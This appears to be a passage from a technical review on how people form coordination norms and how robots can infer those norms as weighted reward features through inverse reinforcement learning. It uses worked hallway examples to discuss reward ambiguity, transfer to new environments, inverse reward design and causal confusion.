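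- **Collisions.** The number of rounds with a collision fell between the two models' predictions and differed significantly from both.
- **Variety.** Ho and colleagues also measured how many different combinations of rows a pair used, by the entropy of their frequencies. People scored 0.68, the norm learners 0.34 and the best responders 1.34.

People also won more rounds than the best responders, but that comparison is unfair, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated players learned only between rounds, so two best responders could keep colliding within a round, while people could change their minds after one collision.

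The evidence on switching is weaker than it looks. Best responders switch only because the model breaks ties at random. A best responder who repeated the previous choice when two options were equally good would stay in the middle after the first success, the partner would stay on top, and the pair would look just like a pair of norm learners. Ho and colleagues mention this assumption in a footnote and leave it to future studies to rule out. The hallway results therefore show that people stick to what has worked, but give little reason to think that people store it as weights on features.

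### Moving to a new layout

A change of layout can distinguish a norm learned as a habit from one learned as weighted features, as it did in the L-shaped hall. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) modeled habit in similar games as a bonus for joint actions that the pair had often taken before. They note that such a norm does not generalize across environments.

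Ho and colleagues' second experiment tests whether people's norms carry over. Pairs played ten rounds in a courtyard where they could head straight for their goals through the entrances, then ten rounds in a courtyard where they first had to move up to reach the entrances. Ho and colleagues simulated learners with three sets of features:

- **Goal-relative features** record whether each player is above, below or level with the goal.
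- **Entrance-relative features** do the same for the entrances. Both of these sets are landmark-based, because they relate a player to a fixed place.
- **Agent-relative features** record whether one player is above, below or level with the other.

The sets can imply different paths. Suppose the entrances are level with the goals in the first courtyard and one row higher in the second. A player who passed above both in the first courtyard can pass above the goal in the second by walking straight through at the height of the entrances, but has to move up one row to pass above the entrances too. If the norm is only that player 1 passes above player 2, three pairs of rows satisfy it, so it doesn't determine which row either player should take.

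Ho and colleagues excluded three of the 45 pairs because of technical errors. For each remaining player, they found the row that the player used most often in each courtyard. The two choices were related (χ²(4) = 27.45, p < .001), so some of what people did in the first courtyard carried over to the second. The test treats players as independent, but a player whose partner takes the top row has to take another. Halving the statistic as a crude correction still leaves it at 13.7, above the usual significance threshold of 9.5.

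The evidence about which features people used is weaker. Ho and colleagues compared the tables of human and simulated choices by eye and thought the human table resembled a mixture of the two landmark-based ones. They then fitted a mixture of all three models to the same data, and the best fit was 0.79 goal-relative, 0.21 entrance-relative and 0 agent-relative. They give no margin of error for these shares and did not test the mixture on new players. The shares describe the group, so they could mean that about four in five players thought about their goals, or that every player thought mostly about goals and a little about entrances.

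The zero means only that agent-relative features did not help explain this table. The players needed to know which row to take, and in this game a landmark specifies a row better than the other player's position does. Other norms, such as leaving space around a stranger, need agent-relative features because they have to refer to the other person.

Other explanations could also account for the correlation. Some players may have preferred the top row regardless of what their partner did. The players also kept the same partner, and every pair encountered the two courtyards in the same order. A stronger test would give each player a new partner who had learned the opposite arrangement elsewhere.

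The landmark-based features are also separate for player 1 and player 2. The model can learn that player 1 passes in the middle and player 2 on top, but this is an arrangement between two particular people, and a third person would have no weights to follow. Anyone could apply a single feature such as "right of one's own direction of travel", but Ho and colleagues did not include it in the sets they compared. The players also didn't have to work out what their partners wanted. Everyone knew that both were trying to reach their goals, so the learner could attribute any other regularity to the norm. In a real corridor, someone on the left might be following a local rule or heading for a door on that side.

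### What people weigh when they settle on a norm

The hallway has six solutions, and Ho and colleagues' model treats them much alike. In many situations some solutions are cheaper, fairer or simpler than others. Yu and Thompson (2024), in *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, studied how pairs choose among them. Two players who could not communicate each picked one of four parking spots, two orange and two purple, on 12 successive days. They received a discount if they parked in the same colour zone and paid a high price if they picked the same spot. The prices after the discount were as follows:

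| Condition | Two orange spots | Two purple spots | Pair's saving on purple | Price gap on purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 10 | 8 + 13 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 | 1 + 13 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 | 8 + 1 | 11 | 7 |

In condition 1, nearly all of the 51 pairs settled on orange, with each player returning to the same spot. Orange was still the most common choice among the 51 pairs in condition 2, although it cost the pair more. More pairs in that condition failed to form any norm. Fixed spots on purple became much more common in condition 3, which had 42 pairs. Few pairs in any condition took turns on the low-cost purple spot, even though doing so is fair and keeps costs low.

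Yu and Thompson explain these choices with another weighted sum. It scores a whole plan τ for several days, where Ho and colleagues' formula scores a single state:

U(τ) = w_j·(joint reward) + w_f·(fairness) − w_c·(complexity)

The complexity of a plan is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Keeping the same spots for four days needs one operation, "repeat". Alternating needs two, because the program must join two days together and then repeat them. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of a plan grows exponentially with its score. With the complexity weight fixed at 0.33, the best-fitting weights were 1.43 for joint reward and 0.22 for fairness. For pairs not used in the fitting, the distance between the predicted and real mix of norms was 0.14, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.63 for a model without the complexity term and 0.57 for a model with only that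 term.

The evidence for fairness is weaker. Yu and Thompson did not test a model with joint reward and complexity but without fairness. They interpret the rise in fixed purple spots between conditions 2 and 3 as evidence that people tolerate small inequalities better than large ones. But as the table shows, the pair's saving on purple also nearly doubled between the two conditions, which would attract even players who did not care about fairness.

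Their model also doesn't learn. It predicts which norms a population of pairs will form, but not what a player will do after seeing the partner's last move. The two approaches could be combined by giving simple and profitable norms a higher prior probability, then having a learner like Ho and colleagues' update those probabilities as the game goes on.

Pairs may also learn how much weight to give each player's points. In one of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' games, one player has to walk around the other and ends the round with 7 points instead of 9. Their model plans for the pair by maximizing w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the players' points, and infers w from who gave way in earlier rounds. A player who went around last time becomes more likely to go around next time. Because the model uses w in planning, the same arrangement could apply in a hall of any shape, so a weight on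 a person can transfer just as a weight on a feature can. Weights on people would not explain the courtyard results, since Ho and colleagues paid both players the same bonus and nothing for saving steps.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model on about 50 pairs of people in each of four games. Its predictions of how often each pair would succeed together correlated with the actual rates at 0.96 or 0.97. High correlations were easier to reach because the model saw each pair's earlier rounds before predicting the next, but simpler versions that could only compete or only cooperate did worse. Each pair stayed in one layout for all 30 rounds, so the published results do not test whether w carries over to a new layout.

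### Which features do pairs pick up?

Ho and colleagues chose the six features in the hallway, but partners can converge on a norm only if they notice similar things. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans*, gave pairs several features to choose from. In each of 30 rounds, two players decided separately whether to press a button. In the simpler version of the game, if exactly one pressed, that player gained 7 points and the other gained 3. If both pressed, each lost a point, and if neither did, each gained one. Before every round they saw a coloured die, which had no effect on the points. Players could use its colour to decide who pressed, or ignore it and take turns.

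In the researchers' model, each player keeps a tally for every die colour and for odd and even rounds. A tally goes up by one when the partner presses in that kind of round and down by one when the partner doesn't. The attraction of pressing is

U(press) = −w_turn·v_turn − w_colour·v_colour

where v_turn and v_colour are the tallies for the current round. If the partner has pressed in four of five red rounds, the tally for red is 3, and a player with a positive colour weight becomes less inclined to press on red. The weights differ from person to person and express how much attention each player pays to colours or to turns.

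The first experiment, with 118 usable participants, only modestly supported the model. Players pressed in 72 per cent of rounds when the die showed their own colour, 58 per cent when it showed a neutral colour and 45 per cent when it showed their partner's. The model predicted 67.0 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 61.5 per cent for a simple reinforcement learner that repeats actions that were rewarded. On the stricter of two measures that penalize extra parameters, however, the reinforcement learner best described 30 people and the model 24.

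The second experiment used fewer colours and fixed payoffs, and the gap widened to 73.6 against 59.7 per cent. On the stricter measure, the model now described 44 of 126 people best and the reinforcement learner 18. Le Pargneux and colleagues had fitted the weights to the same choices used to calculate these percentages, so the percentages probably overstate both models' accuracy. The comparison did not include best-response models.

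The researchers counted 29 pairs in the second experiment that followed matching strategies for most of the game. Nine used colours, nine took turns, and in eleven one player always pressed while the other never did. When the die could only show yellow, more pairs took turns. People playing the same game can evidently base a norm on different features, so a robot that joins them has to learn which features they use and how heavily each is weighted.

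An arbitrary norm can also be a ranking. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, gave pairs of people a colour-matching game that other researchers had designed for baboons. The pairs formed conventions that amounted to arbitrary rankings of the colours, and they took longer when they had more information. An earlier conference abstract, *Experimental Emergence of Conventions in Humans*, reports that pairs kept their conventions even after they could see each other's screens. A ranking is close to a list of weights, one for each colour, and it would determine the choice between two colours the pair had never seen together.

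### Keeping a precedent and giving it up

*Abstraction Facilitates Coordination in Repeated Social Interactions* is the closest successor to the courtyard experiment. Participants had to agree on patterned sequences of clicks on a grid, and the researchers changed the grid's layout step by step. After only a few interactions, participants shared an abstract version of their solution and applied its core features to new grids. What they carried over depended predictably on which solutions had worked first. This supports the general idea that people transfer features of a solution rather than the moves, but it doesn't show that they add those features up with weights, since a person could also carry over a verbal rule such as "start in a corner and go round".

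Researchers also disagree about how people move from uncertainty to a settled norm. According to Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click*, a 2026 study found that people first sample different behaviours and then commit firmly once a pattern passes a threshold. The threshold comes from a principle that linguists devised to explain how children learn grammar. The outlet presents the finding as evidence against the idea that people learn norms through complex calculation. But sudden commitment alone would not count against Ho and colleagues' account, because their learner follows whichever norm is currently most probable and can also change its behaviour abruptly. The two accounts would make different predictions about how many exceptions people tolerate before giving up a norm.

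People also abandon norms when following them means giving up too much. *Balancing precedent and mutual benefit in human coordination* reports two preregistered experiments in which 510 people made 30,420 choices. They could keep following an established precedent as it became less efficient, or try to move to a better solution together. The experiments showed a shifting trade-off between the reliability of the precedent and the possible gain from leaving it. The formula R_task + R_norm implies a trade-off of this kind, as the example of the urgent errand in the hall illustrated. Ho and colleagues' experiments could not measure how large a loss people accept before dropping a norm. The weights in those experiments were limited to −1, 0 and 1, and all rows were equally profitable, so players never lost anything by following the norm.

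## When do learned weights give the right behaviour in a new environment?

The learner that watched one person take route A ended up with the weights (−1.76, +0.44, −1). Suppose the robot moves to a third hall, where two eight-step routes lead to the door. Route E stays on the right and passes three people. Route F passes nobody but includes one step on the left.

| Weights | Route E (0, 3, 8) | Route F (1, 0, 8) | Choice |
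|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (−1.76, +0.44, −1) | −6.68 | −9.76 | E |
| True (−2, −5, −1) | −23 | −10 | F |

The robot walks past three people to avoid one step on the left, which loses 13 points under the true weights. In the first hall, the wrong weight on people did no harm because the weight on the left side was enough to make the robot choose route A.

The robot would correct the mistake if it watched someone take route F in the third hall. The learned weights give F a probability of only 0.04, so the expected number of steps near a person is 2.87. The observed number would be 0, and an update of the same size as before would lower the weight on people from +0.44 to −0.99 and move the weight on the left side from −1.76 to −1.28. With these new weights, the robot would choose F here and still choose A in the first hall. But a robot with nobody to watch in the third hall has to rely on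 what the earlier demonstrations could show.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

The degeneracy that Ng and Russell found is also called *reward ambiguity*. Only some of the differences between the compatible rewards are harmless in a new environment.

The failure in the third hall comes from features that never varied independently. In the first hall, the counts of A minus those of B are (−4, 1, 2), so the learner can only find out the total −4θ₁ + θ₂ + 2θ₃, which is A's lead over B in points. Adding (1, 4, 0) to the weights leaves this total unchanged, because −4 + 4 = 0. Starting from the true weights and adding (1, 4, 0) twice gives the weights of the person who enjoys company:

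| Weights | Lead of A over B | Lead of F over E |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −5, −1), the true weights | 1 | 13 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 3, −1), someone who enjoys company | 1 | −9 |

All three lists predict that 73 per cent of people take route A in the first hall, but their predictions for the third hall differ by up to 22 percentage points.

The scale of the weights is also ambiguous. If people always take the best route, halving every weight doesn't change their choices. If they choose with maximum-entropy probabilities, the learner can infer the scale from how often they take each route, provided it knows how erratic they are. A wrong scale doesn't affect the robot's choice of route if it carries over the whole list of weights, but it can if the robot keeps only the norm weights and adds its own task reward. With the half-size weights (−1, −2.5, −0.5), the robot still takes route A.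 But if it keeps only the first two and supplies its own −1 per step, A scores −12.5 and B scores −12, so it takes B.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, because every policy gains the same total. In a task that ends on arrival, the constant can change which policy is best, because it is added more times on a longer trip. The robot that paced up and down forever because it earned 2 for each step on the right had a reward that differed from the correct one by a constant 2 per step. Several theorems below recover a reward "up to a constant", and they assume tasks where the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

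The last kind of ambiguity is *potential-based shaping*. Pick any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the door and there is no discounting. The robot earns an extra point for each step towards the door and loses a point for each step away from it. Every route to the door from the same starting point earns the same total bonus, equal to the starting distance, so the bonus doesn't affect which route is best.

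*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains how such a bonus can do harm later. A learner may attach it to the action instead of the change in distance. At a junction where the door is to the left, for example, the learned reward might include a point for turning left. In a mirror-image building, turning left leads away from the door but still earns the point.

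*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed starting distribution and transition law, the reward is ambiguous only up to shaping and changes to the reward for things the expert never does. The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's behaviour exactly and that the expert's choices are random in a known way, which is why the scale of the reward is not ambiguous too.

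### What a learner can tell from one environment or two

Most of this theory assumes an expert who receives a bonus for varying their choices, in addition to the reward. The expert takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes, much like the walkers in the maximum-entropy model. Most of the theorems also compare environments that have the same states and actions but different transition laws, such as the same hall with a dry floor and with a wet floor.

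Fu and colleagues guarantee transfer from a single environment by letting the learned reward depend only on the current state. A shaping bonus depends on where an action leads, so a reward of this form cannot include one. Their theorem assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, that the learned reward produces the right behaviour everywhere in the training environment, and that the environment meets a technical condition on which states can follow which. An environment meets this condition if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay put. Under these assumptions, the learned reward produces the right behaviour under every transition law.

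The norm reward θ·φ(s) has the form that this theorem needs. A weight on "spoke politely" doesn't, because that feature depends on the action. The theorem doesn't apply to the robot in the third hall, because it requires the right behaviour from every square and the robot's learner saw only one choice between two routes from one starting point. Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that only a reward of this form can work under every transition law. That seems too strong, since a bonus for getting closer to the door is harmless everywhere if the robot remeasures the distance in each building.

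Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow rewards that depend on actions and use a second expert to reduce the ambiguity. They start from an earlier result about one expert. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes the observed policy π optimal. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and λ is the strength of the bonus for variety. One expert therefore leaves as many free numbers as there are states.

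A second expert with the same reward and a different transition law gives a second expression for r, with its own free numbers. Setting the two expressions equal produces one linear equation for each combination of state and action. With |S| states, these equations have 2|S| unknowns, and no data can determine a constant added to the reward. The learner can therefore recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the *rank* of the system, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues randomly generated environments with 18 states, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The condition also held for two grids of 100 squares that differed only in how often a move went astray, and for two experts in the same grid environment who discounted the future differently.

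The condition always fails if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. We cannot tell from people's behaviour whether they like rain if they can do nothing about it. This is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues found that, in a grid with changing wind, four experts under different wind patterns were enough to compute the best policy for other patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. Similarly, a robot that cannot influence how crowded its hall is could put any weight on crowdedness without changing its behaviour. The weight would matter in a building where the robot can choose between a crowded corridor and an empty one.

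A reward is easier to recover when its features are known. Rolland and colleagues derive a rank condition for rewards that are weighted sums of d features, and they apply it to a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With no restriction on the reward, the rank is 552, below the 799 needed. If the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the enlarged system has rank 803, which is the required 2|S| + d, so the three weights can be recovered exactly. The reward has no undetermined constant because no weighted sum of these three features is a nonzero constant.

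### When the data are limited

Rank conditions assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the learned reward can fail badly in a new environment when it doesn't. They describe two environments with two states each, where the expert prefers one state but has almost no influence on which comes next. The expert's behaviour is then nearly random, and a reward that favours the other state explains it almost as well as the true one. The rank condition still holds, because the expert's influence is not quite zero in one of the environments. In a third environment, where actions do determine the next state, the reversed reward leads the agent away from the state the expert prefers.

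One can picture the rewards compatible with each environment as a line. Two environments leave only the point where the lines cross. With limited data, each line widens into a band, and two bands that cross at a narrow angle overlap for a long stretch. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compute the relevant angle, ω, from the two transition laws and prove that

transfer error ≤ fitting error / (c · sin²(ω/2))

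The fitting error is the larger of the two experts' shortfalls from optimal behaviour under the learned reward, and c is a constant that depends on the problem. The bound holds for every new transition law with the same states and actions. When the angle ω is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

The constant in the bound can be very large. When the bonus for variety is the usual entropy, the bound contains the factor exp(2R / (λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound describes the worst case, and their simulations gave better results. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The stronger the wind, and so the larger the angle, the better the learned reward worked in a south wind or after the researchers swapped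 the directions of the actions. But they gave the learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert, far more than a robot is likely to collect in a corridor.

The bound also gets worse as people become more consistent, because occasional lapses give more information about the size of a weight than perfect behaviour does. In the third hall, for example, route F leads by 13 points under the true weights. If it led by 8, practically everyone would still take it, so the learner could not tell the two cases apart.

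One expert is enough if the change is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error by the larger of two terms, one proportional to the fitting error and the other to the squared sine of the largest angle between the old and new transition laws. Weights that a robot learned on a dry floor should therefore work reasonably well on a slightly damp one. Both of their results apply to weighted sums of features, but neither uses the fact that there are only a few weights to learn.

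### Choosing where to watch

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do make use of it. They assume a reward that is linear in known features and let the learner choose the environment for each new batch of demonstrations. To compare environments, they measure how strongly the expert's best policy responds when the weights change in a given direction v. In a hall with two routes and no slipping, with λ = 1, their measure comes to

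information = p(1 − p) · (d·v)²

where p is the probability of one of the routes and d is the difference between the routes' feature counts. For the direction (1, 4, 0), d·v is 0 in the first hall and −11 in the third, where d is (1, −3, 0). Only a walk through the third hall can show how far the weights have drifted in this direction.

Their method adds up the information from all demonstrations so far, then selects the environment for the next ones by how much its best policy depends on what the learner still doesn't know. It can't start this way, because p depends on the unknown weights. A learner with the weights (0, 3, −1) would predict route E with a probability above 0.999, so p(1 − p) would be almost 0. The learner would then rate the third hall as useless, even though one walk there would prove its prediction wrong. Villin and colleagues therefore begin by collecting demonstrations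 in every available environment in turn.

They prove that after this first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Their setting may also suit buildings better than the earlier theorems, because they count the starting position as part of the environment. One could therefore treat several halls as a single large map with a different starting point in each.

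The proof assumes that the learner knows how consistent the expert is, and a wrong guess adds to the error. For environments outside the available set, the guarantee includes an error that more data can't remove. If the right behaviour in a new hall depends on a weight that made no difference in any of the available halls, choosing carefully among those halls doesn't help.

### Averaging over the rewards that remain

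Sometimes the robot has to act before anyone can give it more demonstrations. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) distinguish three options. The robot can pick any one of the compatible rewards, as it did in the third hall. It can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the compatible rewards. Or it can minimize its average loss over them, which Lazzati and Metelli recommend. This means planning with the average reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's work. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the *centroid*.

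An average over rewards depends on how much each reward counts. In their simplest prior, Ramachandran and Amir treated all rewards between fixed limits as equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen anything. They construct priors that treat all policies alike in the training environment, and the resulting centroids are simple. For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's own action in each state the expert visited and 0 to any other action there.

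This comes close to storing the norm as a list of actions. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations in which each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, and the resulting policies still tended to replay the expert's actions. They defend the approach by arguing that no method does better on average for a learner that makes no further assumptions.

Knowing the features is a further assumption, and a strong one. Lazzati and Metelli did not work out centroids for weighted features, but the calculation is simple for the first hall. Suppose 73 per cent of people take route A and the weight per step is −1. The compatible weights then lie on the line θ₂ = 3 + 4θ₁. If θ₁ and θ₂ can each be anywhere between −5 and 5, the average along this line is (−0.75, 0, −1). The weight on passing people is then 0, so in the third hall the robot takes route E past three of them. If the designer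 also assumes that nobody is attracted to the left side or to passing strangers, θ₁ and θ₂ must both be 0 or less. The average becomes about (−1.38, −2.5, −1), and the robot takes route F.

The walkers did the same thing in both cases. The outcome changed because of the designer's assumption about the signs of the weights. That assumption is reasonable for most norms, but it would mislead the robot about anyone who enjoys company.

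### Features that training never contained

In the third hall, the learner had encountered all the features before. A new building may contain something that was in none of the training halls. Suppose a designer wrote the correct weights (−2, −5, −1) but never thought of wet paint. A robot that takes the list literally gives wet paint a weight of 0 and walks through it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers usually test a reward in some training environment and keep it if the robot behaves well there. The method therefore assumes that a designer is more likely to write a list of weights θ̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by the true weights θ. By Bayes' theorem,

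P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β θ·μ̃) / Z(θ)

Here μ̃ is the list of feature counts the robot produces in training when it follows θ̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(θ) sums the same exponential over every list of weights the designer could have written.

If there was no wet paint in training, its count is 0 in μ̃ and in every term of Z(θ), so the weight on wet paint drops out of the formula and its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot can infer that the written 0 is not evidence about wet paint. It has some reason to trust the weight on people, because that weight did affect its behaviour in training.

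Computing Z(θ) exactly is usually impossible, because it requires solving a planning problem for every list the designer might have written. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations reuses the previous methods. The robot computes what it would do in training under θ̃, treats this behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

It then has to plan with the result. Suppose route G takes 8 steps, two of them through wet paint, and route H takes 12 dry steps. Neither route has anybody nearby or any steps on the left. The weight on wet paint is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

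| Weight on wet paint | Route G | Route H |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −28 | −12 |
| 0 | −8 | −12 |
| +10 | 12 | −12 |

The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes G, as it would if it took the written list literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw several lists of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case reward. The robot then takes H, whose worst-case reward is −12, compared with −28 for G.

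The route a robot chooses with this kind of caution depends on the reference point for the feature counts. Suppose the designer subtracts G's counts from those of both routes, so that G always scores 0. Under any single list of weights, the better route stays the same. But H now scores 16, −4 or −24, depending on the weights, and because its worst score is below 0, the cautious robot takes G through the paint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the average feature counts from training worked best. They suspect this was because their test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

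They also compared two ways of finding the worst case, for the whole route at once or separately at each step. The second is more pessimistic but was much more reliable with few samples, because a single sample has to be pessimistic about only one type of ground rather than every type on the route.

#### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds with dirt, grass and a target. The simulated designer wanted the robot to reach the target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. In the test maps, 5 per cent of the ground was lava, which the designer had not foreseen.

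In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The posterior left open which sensor the designer cared about, because the training data could not settle it, so the cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered the misleading squares less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

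The hardest version had no feature for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the type of ground. When the designer fitted a weighted sum directly to these numbers, the results were similar to those in the simpler versions. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target. Being cautious about the weights doesn't help much when the features don't distinguish a new type of ground from a familiar one.

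The results show that the method can work when the designer makes the kind of mistake it assumes. All the designers were simulated. People may make more systematic mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave tests with human designers to future work.

#### The price of caution

The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. If the two unfamiliar steps on route G were worth +10 each, the robot would still take route H and lose 24 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In a real building something is nearly always unfamiliar, so a robot that plans for the worst case could take long detours around harmless objects such as doormats and Christmas trees. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

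Another option is to give the robot more evidence at the start. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one posterior, so the designer doesn't have to find a single list that works everywhere. The robot then plans with the average weights, so it would still walk through the wet paint unless one of the training environments contained some. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the caution and describes it as a preference for actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. This would again favour route H.

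All of this assumes that some weighted sum of the robot's features comes close to what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this assumption by allowing any class of true rewards for which the robot can approximately compute a posterior. The original method, though, is strictly limited by the choice of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that if the robot recorded each type of ground as amounts of red, green and blue, no set of weights would represent the true reward well. The posterior would then be spread over weights that are all wrong.

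## What makes a feature suitable for new situations?

A norm carries over to a new place only if its features also carry over. In the lava experiment, being cautious about the weights hardly helped when the features made lava look like a familiar kind of ground.

Ho and colleagues state three requirements for features. Group members need similar enough features, or they can't tell which norm the group is using. The features must be expressive enough to specify that norm. They must also be abstract enough to apply elsewhere, or people would have to learn a suitable norm from scratch in every new place.

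A feature can meet all three requirements and still mislead a robot in the next building. At least four more seem necessary:

- The robot must be able to compute the feature in the new place, and the value must mean the same there. Suppose a robot loses 5 points for each person it passes and 1 point for each step. On a map with squares half the size, five steps cover half the distance, so the robot will go only half as far out of its way to avoid someone. Measuring routes in metres would prevent this.
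- The feature must reflect the reason for the norm and not something that merely accompanied it during training.
- The feature must have varied in the learner's experience, and independently of the others, unlike the left-hand side and closeness to people in the first hall.
- The list must be short enough to learn from the data available.

### Passing on the right, described in three ways

Take a hall that runs north and is three columns wide, with column 1 in the west, column 3 in the east and a door at the end of column 2. People walking to the door meet someone coming down the middle. They step to their right into column 3 and step back after passing. Passing in column 1 would take equally long, but nobody does it. A learner could describe what people avoid with any of three features:

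- **Grid coordinates:** 1 for each step in column 1.
- **The doorway:** 1 for each step to the left of the doorway, as seen by someone facing it.
- **The other walker:** 1 for each step on which an oncoming walker is alongside on one's right.

Suppose passing takes four steps in a side column and the other walker is alongside for one of them. Passing on the left has feature counts of (4, 4, 1), and passing on the right has (0, 0, 0). Any negative weights on these features explain why people pass on the right. A maximum-entropy learner that starts with all three weights at zero will change them in the ratio 4 to 4 to 1. It therefore puts the least weight on the feature that involves the other walker, even though the other walker is the reason for stepping aside.

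In the next example, three robots each have one feature, with a weight of −2 on the feature and −1 on each step, and are moved to other halls.

If the hall runs east, column 1 lies across the robot's path. The robot spends the same number of steps in that column whichever side it passes on, so the coordinates give it no preference, and it picks the wrong side half the time. If the hall runs south, column 1 is on the robot's right, and the coordinates lead it to the wrong side every time. The other two features turn with the hall and still lead it to the correct side.

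Next, suppose the hall is empty, a bench blocks the middle, and going around it on the left saves two steps. The robots that use the coordinates or the doorway feature would lose 8 points for taking four steps on the left, so they take the longer way on the right. The third robot goes left because its feature is 0 everywhere. This is correct if the norm concerns passing people, but wrong if the norm is to keep right at all times. The learner can't tell which norm applies, because there was always someone to pass in the training hall.

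Finally, take a hall five columns wide with doors at the ends of columns 2 and 4. Column 3 is to the right of one door and to the left of the other, so the designer has to specify which doorway counts. Suppose it is the one the robot is heading for. The robot walks up column 2 towards the left-hand door while someone comes down column 3. Column 2 carries no penalty under the coordinates or the doorway feature, so the robots using those walk straight on and pass on the wrong side. The third robot would lose 2 points by doing the same, but passing correctly would mean moving over to column 4 and back. That adds four steps, which is a bigger loss, so it walks straight on too. It would cross over if the weight were −5.

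| Hall | Grid coordinates | Doorway | Other walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, running north | Right | Right | Right |
| Running east | Either side | Right | Right |
| Running south | Left | Right | Right |
| Empty, with a bench | Right, by a detour | Right, by a detour | Left, the short way |
| Two doors | Left | Left | Left, or right if the weight is −5 |

Another advantage of the feature based on the other walker is that two people can follow it at once. If each avoids having the other on the right, they move to opposite sides and pass. But if both stay out of column 1, or both stay to the right of the same doorway, they both step into column 3 and meet again. Like the agent-relative features in the courtyard games, though, this feature doesn't determine the exact path, which the walkers have to settle between them.

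### Causal confusion

Researchers use the term *causal confusion* for a learner's reliance on something that correlates with what matters instead of on what matters itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a computer game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. These agents learn the wrong goal even though they receive the correct reward during training. A robot that has to infer the reward can also go wrong while inferring it.

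*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied how this happens in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program compared pairs of recorded attempts by their true reward, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained robots on the learned reward and on the true one.

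| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones. The failures therefore came from the rewards, which the robots had maximized well.

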